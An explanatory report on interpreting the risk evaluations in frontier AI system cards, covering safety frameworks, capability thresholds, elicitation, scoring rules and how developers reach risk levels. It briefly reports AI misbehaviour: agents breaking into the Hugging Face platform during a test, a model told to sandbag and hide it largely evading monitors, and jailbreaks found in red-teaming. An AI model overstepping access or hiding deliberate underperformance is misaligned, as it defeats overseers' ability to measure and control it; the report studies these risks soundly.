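# How to interpret the risk evaluations in frontier AI system cards across model generations

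## What is a system card, and what does its risk section contain?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, what protections the developer put in place, and how the developer decided to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card", while Google DeepMind and xAI say "model card". This report is about the cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their risk sections cover abilities that could contribute to very large harms, chiefly helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research.

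Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) begins by saying that it provides "essential information" on known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. But the developer writes the card about its own product, picks most of the tests and decides which details to withhold. The card partly reports test results and partly argues for a decision the company has already made.

### How the form grew

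The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published a list of biological safety evaluations. The earliest developer card on the list is OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4. OpenAI tested that model by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out a model's harmful abilities. The entries for 2024 include cards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3, GPT-4o and o1. The developers tested most of these models with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). Some ran controlled studies with human participants, and OpenAI used red-teaming again for o1.

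For some time, developers published system cards inconsistently. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Google later published a card, which Fortune described as similar in length and detail to Meta's card for Llama 4. Safety experts criticized both as thin. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

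By 2026 the leading developers' cards had become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, has 319 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists sections up to page 210. Most of the later card has little to do with catastrophic risk, since it also covers political bias, honesty, coding benchmarks and the model's welfare. The chapter on severe risks and a separate one on cyber ability together take up about 45 pages.

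Developers also put the risk section in different places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) has it as the tenth chapter, "Preparedness", which begins on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts the preparedness assessment near the front. Anthropic uses the heading "RSP evaluations", after its Responsible Scaling Policy, and keeps most of the cyber results elsewhere. Google DeepMind summarizes its results in the card and gives them in full in separate safety reports.

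Developers may revise a card after publishing it. Within four weeks of publishing Astra's card, OpenAI had revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured test, reworded parts of the chapter on alignment (whether a model acts as its developer and users intend), and added appendices on two smaller models and an agent product. An addendum may cover a smaller model that has no card of its own, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does for GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publication. One correction concerned the effort setting at which the model had done best on one test. Anyone who cites a figure from a card should note the version.

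### Framework, system card and risk report

Each card draws on a safety framework, a set of rules the developer wrote for itself before knowing how a particular model would perform. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) refers to a Risk Management Framework, whose two main risk categories are malicious use and loss of control. A framework typically defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. It also commits the developer to some way of detecting when a model reaches one. Developers revise their frameworks too, though less often than they change their models. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

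The system card applies those rules to one release. Anthropic also periodically publishes a risk report, which assesses the danger from all of its models together and describes its protections in depth. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models and conduct as of July 15. In the Fable 5.1 card, dated September 1, Anthropic mainly explains how the new model changes that assessment. Anthropic refers the reader to the risk report for its reasons for thinking that some risk from biological and chemical misuse remains, so the card alone does not contain the full argument.

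Developers also rely on their earlier findings about stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk summary by noting that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. OpenAI did not run its most advanced biological tests on GPT-6 Luna, a small model, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every easier test. A test missing from a less capable model's card may mean only that the developer inferred the answer from its findings about a stronger model.

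### Capability, risk and uplift

Capability is what a model can do. Risk is the chance and scale of harm once the model is in use. It depends on the model's capability and also on who has access, what they want, what other obstacles they face, and which safeguards are in place. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), account checks, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model).

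Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show the difference between capability and risk. They are the same model with identical weights, so their underlying capability is equal. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra blocks in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed, only to vetted users. Giving an anonymous stranger access to Mythos would therefore be riskier than giving them access to Fable.

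A capability level normally describes the model before safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its levels as those at which models, "without additional mitigations, could pose severe risk". When OpenAI rates a model High in biology, it means that the model needs safeguards of a certain strength, not that the product customers use is highly dangerous. Assessed risk can also change for reasons other than capability. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

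Uplift, which connects a model's capability with harm, is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A model that can recite a textbook may score well on an exam yet give almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes controlled studies from benchmarks and red-teaming. In a controlled study, researchers compare a group that uses the model with a group that uses existing resources such as internet search.

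### The argument in a risk section

The risk section of a card is an argument in five steps: a feared scenario, tests of the abilities the scenario requires, a judgement about a threshold, safeguards, and a claim about the remaining risk. OpenAI's chapter on GPT-6 Astra contains all five but puts the scenarios after the test results.

For biology, OpenAI considers a novice who tries to produce a known pathogen and, at the higher level, an expert who pursues a novel one, and asks what would stop them. It hypothesizes that the novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge acquired only at the bench. The company has three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, which it keeps private because they could help a real attacker. It publishes outlines of its cyber scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through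 a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the international financial system. OpenAI also considers a case with no malicious user, in which Astra takes an unauthorized and harmful action on its own.

This first step relies more on expert judgement than on data. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from such scenarios "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

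Nobody can test the feared event itself, so developers test the model on the obstacles a person would face in causing it. OpenAI believes that a novice would get stuck at troubleshooting, so its four tests for the High level required Astra to find errors in laboratory procedures and answer questions that normally take hands-on experience. For the expert's scenario, Astra had to predict such things as how a mutation changes a protein's function. OpenAI calls these tasks proxies, and their value depends on whether it has identified the right obstacles. If novices failed mostly at obtaining materials, a high troubleshooting score would matter less than it seems to.

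The developer then uses the test results to decide how to classify the model. OpenAI gives each test an indicative threshold, a score that it treats as a sign, but not proof, that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High in biology, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution, adding that further laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. Each domain has its own level. Astra is Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The phrase "treat as" matters because a developer can apply a level's safeguards without concluding that the model has reached that level. Anthropic does this for help with known weapons, where it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether its models pass the threshold.

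The level determines the safeguards, which OpenAI applies in layers. It trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier scans each conversation for biological or cyber content and passes what it flags to a second, slower model, which sorts the response into a threat category and blocks it if the danger is high. OpenAI may review, further restrict or ban accounts that are repeatedly flagged, while vetted researchers can apply for more permissive access. Before release, OpenAI also encrypted the model's saved files and monitored its internal use, because Astra's cyber ability made it a hazard inside the company too. OpenAI then tested these defenses with attacks. Its own automated searches found new jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), and it added countermeasures. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

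The last step is the claim about what risk remains. OpenAI's leadership, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". Both the group and the leadership relied on an internal report, and the published text summarizes it without the details that would help attackers. Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophe through help with known weapons "low, but still not negligible". Neither judgment is numerical, and an outsider cannot derive either from the test scores. A card gives the most evidence in the middle of the argument, where it reports scores and baselines, and less for the conclusion, which the public has most reason to care about.

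### Which version developers test, and what a score means

A model goes through many versions before release. Developers save snapshots of it during training and release the last one. They may also make a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers run many biological capability tests after a model's later training but before adding mitigations.

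The model version tested can differ from test to test within one card. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for red-teaming, uplift trials and several automated tests on known weapons, where refusals would have lowered the scores. That snapshot still refused occasionally. Anthropic used the final version for its automated tests on novel weapons. The summary of the chapter on these tests contradicts this by stating that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, so the descriptions of individual tests are a safer guide to which version was used.

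Small differences between versions of a model can reverse a test result. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, describes tests of several variants built on the same snapshot. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's external classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

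Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. The same model would have failed under a one-day limit.

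The rule has exceptions. A score may overstate a model's ability because the model saw the answers, or something close to them, in training. Some published figures are also upper bounds by design. For example, in its High biology tests, OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, in case the model could have answered correctly.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them, and a new model's result doesn't show how far it has improved on the last one. With Astra, OpenAI retired two cyber tests for this reason and was considering doing the same for two of its four High biology tests. In Anthropic's simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company's framework associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the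 test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

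## What do the risk levels mean, and how have their definitions changed?

Each developer briefly defines the risk levels in its system cards in its own safety framework, and the industry has no common scale. OpenAI uses the same two levels for biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Anthropic has formal thresholds for biology and AI research but none for cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind includes expected harm in several of its definitions. All three companies have revised their frameworks, so the same label can mean different things on cards published a year apart.

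### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the risk from models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

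In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has no low or medium level. High and Critical now describe capability, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the change, describes High capability as capability that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as capability that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

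| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology | An expert can develop a novel threat, or anyone "with basic training in a relevant field" can create a threat | A novice gets "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat |
| Critical, biology | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all can create a known one, or the model and lab equipment can do the whole job without people | The same, without the clause about anyone at all |
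| High, cyber | The model alone develops "high-value exploits against hardened targets" as proofs of concept, or carries out an attack from a detailed strategy | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Critical, cyber | The model alone develops working zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | The zero-day exploits need only work in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; the clause on novel attacks is unchanged |
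| High, AI research | The model completes open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step toward self-improvement | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong "mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| Critical, AI research | The model does AI research fully autonomously, or can survive and replicate on its own, or can steal its own weights | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

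A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, and an exploit is a working method of using such a flaw to attack a system.

In biology, both levels became narrower. OpenAI originally rated a model High if it could help create even a weak novel threat, which OpenAI saw as an early sign of catastrophic ones. Under the 2025 text, a model that helps an expert invent a new but fairly mild pathogen reaches neither level. OpenAI also fixed the baseline for novices at what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model can therefore be rated High even if rival chatbots already give the same help.

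In cybersecurity, Critical became easier to reach. No test could show that a model can break all software, but a tester can use a few hard examples to make a reasonable case that it can break "many" systems. OpenAI made such a case for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. Under the 2023 text, exploits like these would have fitted High fairly well, because OpenAI's example for that level was an attack that takes over an iPhone without a click from its owner. Astra's Critical rating is therefore partly due to the 2025 wording as well as to the model's ability.

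OpenAI also stopped assigning levels to some dangers. It now studies autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats, each as a "research category", and handles persuasion outside the framework.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that High in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also objects that High in cyber depends on automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. The old medium level covered that case, because OpenAI had defined it partly by whether a model at least halved the time skilled operators needed for key tasks, but no level has explicitly covered it since 2025.

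The consequences of each level changed too. A High model in biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and a High model in any category needs strong security. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified them. Astra was the first model to test this commitment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical and was pausing internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The halt was partial, since smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. On August 28 OpenAI restarted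 a large training run, and four days later it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI itself decided when the conditions for ending the halt had been met.

The April 2025 wording of the cyber threshold still applied to that decision. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

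### Anthropic: from AI Safety Levels to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic (2023) began with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous ability but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

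At first, an ASL described both a kind of model and a set of protections. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. An ASL then meant only a set of safeguards, and capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3, and required ASL-3 safeguards, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state.

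The two current levels for chemical and biological weapons date from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Its system cards call them CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel ones. Like CBRN-3, CB-1 concerns a person with a basic technical background, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections it already has in place.

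Anthropic also now commits to less when a model crosses a threshold. In 2023 it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do itself from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

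### The rewording of CB-2

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. The potential damages had to be "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

Anthropic replaced this text in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. The new wording, which remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. A model meets this definition if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic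 explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and that the specialists might number in the hundreds. The footnotes also define "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and say the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

The new wording sets a higher bar for the model's help but a lower one for the damage the weapon could do. Suppose a model halves the time an expert team needs, but the team still can't succeed without a leading specialist. The model gives significant help, so it could meet the old wording, but it fails the new one because it doesn't replace the specialist. Now suppose a model does replace the specialist, for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19. It meets the new wording but arguably not the old one, which required far more damage.

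In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the revision "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and says its earlier arguments for why models fell short of CB-2 would still work under the new definition. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the passage in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The entry notes that Anthropic alone made this judgement and carried its old arguments over without redoing the analyses.

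Calling the change a clarification is partly reasonable, because "significantly help" could be read to cover a model that only saved an expert team time on routine work, which is hardly a new kind of danger. But Anthropic's assurance concerns models it had already cleared. It leaves open whether a later, stronger model could meet the old definition without meeting the new one, and the system card for Mythos 5 followed in June. From that point on, a statement that a model is below CB-2 means that it can't stand in for a top specialist, though it may still be of considerable help to experts.

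### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, and its missing one for cyber

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold more often. In 2025 it had two thresholds. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capability. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the entry-level threshold and adopted a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

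Readers asked whether that meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic answered in April that it meant progress. The two differ because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Progress also compounds. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and fitting two such years into one would give an 81-fold gain.

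Since July 2026, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress constant or slowing. The inclusion of expected progress mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

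Anthropic has set no risk threshold for cybersecurity. In 2025 it listed cyber operations, including the discovery of new zero-day exploits, as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but said that the right threshold was unclear and that the same abilities might also serve defense. Version 3.4 has no row for cyber either. Anthropic still tests cyber ability and restricts access because of it, as it did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI formally rated GPT-5.5 High that same month. An Anthropic card can't contain a cyber determination equivalent to High or Critical, so the absence of one does not mean Anthropic found the model safe.

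### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of the company's framework, which added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". In that version, a model reaches the biological level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm, and the cyber level if it does the same for high-impact attacks. The AI research levels instead concern a substantial acceleration of AI progress and the full automation of a research team's work.

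When a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model outside the company. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced AI research abilities, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical. A Google DeepMind model can therefore now trigger a formal response while still below every critical level. The new levels serve part of the purpose that OpenAI's medium level served until 2025. The framework also raises the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

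The other two large American developers, xAI and Meta, each use a different measure. xAI's framework of August 2025 limits how the finished model behaves, requiring it to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. A very capable model can therefore pass by refusing reliably. Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic scenarios and reserves its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of them. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it chose which risks to track.

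### Capability and added harm

These definitions differ in whether they consider only what a model can do or also how much harm it would add to the world. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, whether or not anyone would use it that way. Google DeepMind's cyber level also requires a judgement about consequences.

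A simple formula shows what that judgement involves:

added expected harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here N is the number of attempts per year, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and D is the harm done by a successful attempt. Take an invented case in which a model raises a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If someone tries once in a hundred years, the model adds two expected deaths a year. If ten people try every year, it adds 2,000. The model's ability is the same in both cases. It might meet a threshold for meaningful help to novices in both, but a threshold for severe added harm only in the second. (A model might also tempt more people to try, which would raise N itself.)

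The same can happen in cybersecurity. A model that exploits hardened browsers adds less harm if the attackers who would want such exploits already have them, or if defenders with similar tools usually fix the flaws first. Conversely, a model that automates nothing could add a lot of harm by making thousands of ordinary criminals somewhat more productive, yet meet no threshold based on automation.

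Thresholds based on harm are closer to what the public cares about than thresholds based on ability, but they are harder to test, depend on guesses about attackers, and, unlike ability thresholds, shift as conditions outside the model change. In 2023, when Anthropic based its levels on added risk, it acknowledged that a model might later drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses improved or dangerous information became widely available. But it ruled out lowering a level because other companies had equally dangerous models, since every developer could then excuse itself by pointing to the others.

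Many thresholds mix the two approaches. OpenAI's High level in biology is an uplift threshold because it is defined by how much a model helps relative to a 2021 baseline, but it does not require an estimate of how many people would use that help or what damage they would do.

### The main determinations

Below, "meets" means the developer concluded that the model had reached the threshold, and "does not meet" means the developer concluded that it had not. "Treated as" marks precautionary cases. The next section covers how developers choose between these verdicts.

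| Date | Developer | Model | Threshold | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | Treated as |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Treated as |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 | Does not meet |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | High, cyber | Treated as |
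| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-2, old wording | Does not meet |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | High, cyber | Treated as |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Critical, cyber | Does not meet |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | Treated as |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical, cyber | Does not meet |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra, before release | Critical, cyber | Treated as |
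| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Meets |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | High, biology | Treated as |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology | Does not meet |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | High, AI research | Does not meet |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | Treated as |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | No single model | Automated AI research | Meets, on expected progress |

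Only two of these entries are a plain "meets", and one of them, from November, concerns a company's rate of progress rather than a particular release. Astra went from "treated as" to "meets" in 25 days, as OpenAI gathered more evidence about a model it was already guarding as if it were Critical. The biology labels have hardly changed. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 and gave GPT-6 Astra the same rating 14 months later, so readers have to look at the test scores to see how much biological ability grew in between.

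## How do developers get from test results to a risk level?

Developers judge a model's risk level rather than calculating it from test scores. They compare each score with a threshold for that test, then weigh the results alongside other evidence, such as expert ratings. Two companies with identical scores could assign different risk levels, because each decides where to set the thresholds, how to count refusals, and whether to assume the higher or lower risk when the evidence is unclear.

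### Thresholds for single tests

Most indicative thresholds come from the scores of human experts. OpenAI uses four tests for its High level in biology, and for three of them it set the threshold at the 80th percentile, the score that only a fifth of the experts beat. For the virology test, it used results from SecureBio, which had recruited 36 virologists. They averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, so OpenAI set the threshold at 31%. The other two thresholds come from groups of 19 and 12 scientists. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one person's performance could shift it noticeably.

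Anthropic calls its equivalent thresholds "benchmarks of notable capability". It uses the same virology test but sets its benchmark at the experts' average rather than their 80th percentile. The difference no longer matters much, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 both score above 55%.

OpenAI often has no group of people to compare models with on its Critical tests. It asks models to predict unpublished laboratory results, and it set three of the four thresholds partly through a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits that this is "difficult" and calls the thresholds preliminary. In the fourth test, models predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600 but well above the 0.288 scored by ESM-2, a freely available protein model.

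Anthropic has a related test from the same supplier, Dyno Therapeutics, where the benchmark is to beat ESM-2, and Mythos 5.1 did. The two tests differ in their data and scoring, so nobody can rank the models from these results. The two companies also set very different standards, and someone who read only that Astra was below its threshold and Mythos 5.1 above its benchmark would probably take that difference as a sign that Mythos was far stronger.

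### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind adds a step between testing a model and deciding its risk level. It runs "early warning evaluations" and defines an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level. It sets the threshold below the level itself because a model may improve before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may base the threshold on test results, expert assessments or other information, so it need not be a score.

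When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, usually stronger safeguards. In February 2026, for example, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Reaching an alert threshold therefore doesn't mean that a model has reached the critical level.

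If Google DeepMind decides that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response "may include updating the alert threshold". It may also adjust the threshold if progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small. For AI research, Google DeepMind also looks at how much its own work is speeding up. It reasons that outsiders might put more effort than its testers into getting dangerous biology out of a model, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the critical level and the newer, lower tracked level separately in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

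### Who makes the decision

At all three companies, people inside the company decide the risk level. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a web summary of Anthropic's documents, describes specialists who write up their findings and take comments from colleagues before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. In its framework, Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a committee or an official, and acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

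### Has it, might have it, doesn't have it

Developers need different evidence to claim in a system card that a model has a dangerous capability, that they cannot rule the capability out, or that they have ruled it out.

To show that a model has a capability, testers need to see it do the dangerous task or something very close to it. Weak elicitation can't undermine such a result, since a model that succeeds with poor prompts has still succeeded. The main worry is that the success wasn't genuine, for example because the model remembered the answer. OpenAI claimed that a model had a dangerous capability in September, when it found Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity.

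Developers need much less evidence to say that they can't rule out a capability. They can say this once a model does well on tests that earlier models failed, because the old argument for safety no longer works. OpenAI was in this position in August, when its evidence on Astra's cyber ability was incomplete and further tests could have supported either conclusion.

To rule out a capability, a developer has to find a skill that the capability requires and show that the model lacks it. The skill must be strictly necessary, and testers must have tried hard to get the model to succeed. They also need some assurance that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, which has become harder to get. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

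A test can be better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. If designing a new pathogen requires predicting a protein's behavior, a model that can't make that prediction can't do the design unaided, but a model that can may still lack many other necessary abilities. Anthropic accordingly describes its automated tests for novel weapons as "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

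### Why High can mean less than it sounds

In its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* card, OpenAI applied the High safeguards although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This caution is sensible, but it makes the label weaker evidence about the model. Suppose a company treats a model as High whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that the model has the capability. From the label alone, a reader can conclude only that the company's estimate was 10% or more. The model could have just met that threshold, or it could be one that would almost certainly help a novice.

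Once the relevant safeguards are in place, the company also has less reason to determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing the question in that case. The risk label can therefore stay the same for several generations without anyone finding out whether it is correct.

Card summaries can hide all this. In the executive summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, Anthropic says only that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and that it has treated earlier models as crossing it to be conservative. OpenAI says at the start of its preparedness chapter that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, then explains a few paragraphs later that it is treating the model as High as a precaution. In both cases, the detailed wording matches the evidence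 better.

### How refusals change a score

A refusal-adjusted score is meant to account for questions that the model declined but might have been able to answer. One of OpenAI's High tests for Astra, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, shows how much the method matters.

Astra's raw score was 63.33%, or about 38 correct answers. OpenAI then counted every refusal, and every partial answer that held back the dangerous part, as correct. This raised the score to 90%, or 54 out of 60, which means that Astra had declined about 16 questions. SecureBio uses a different rule and leaves refusals out. Under that rule Astra got 38 right out of the 44 it answered:

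38 ÷ (60 − 16) = 38 ÷ 44 ≈ 86%

The indicative threshold is 80%, a baseline built from the most common expert answer to each question. Astra fails on the raw score but passes under either adjustment, so the result depends on the scoring rule.

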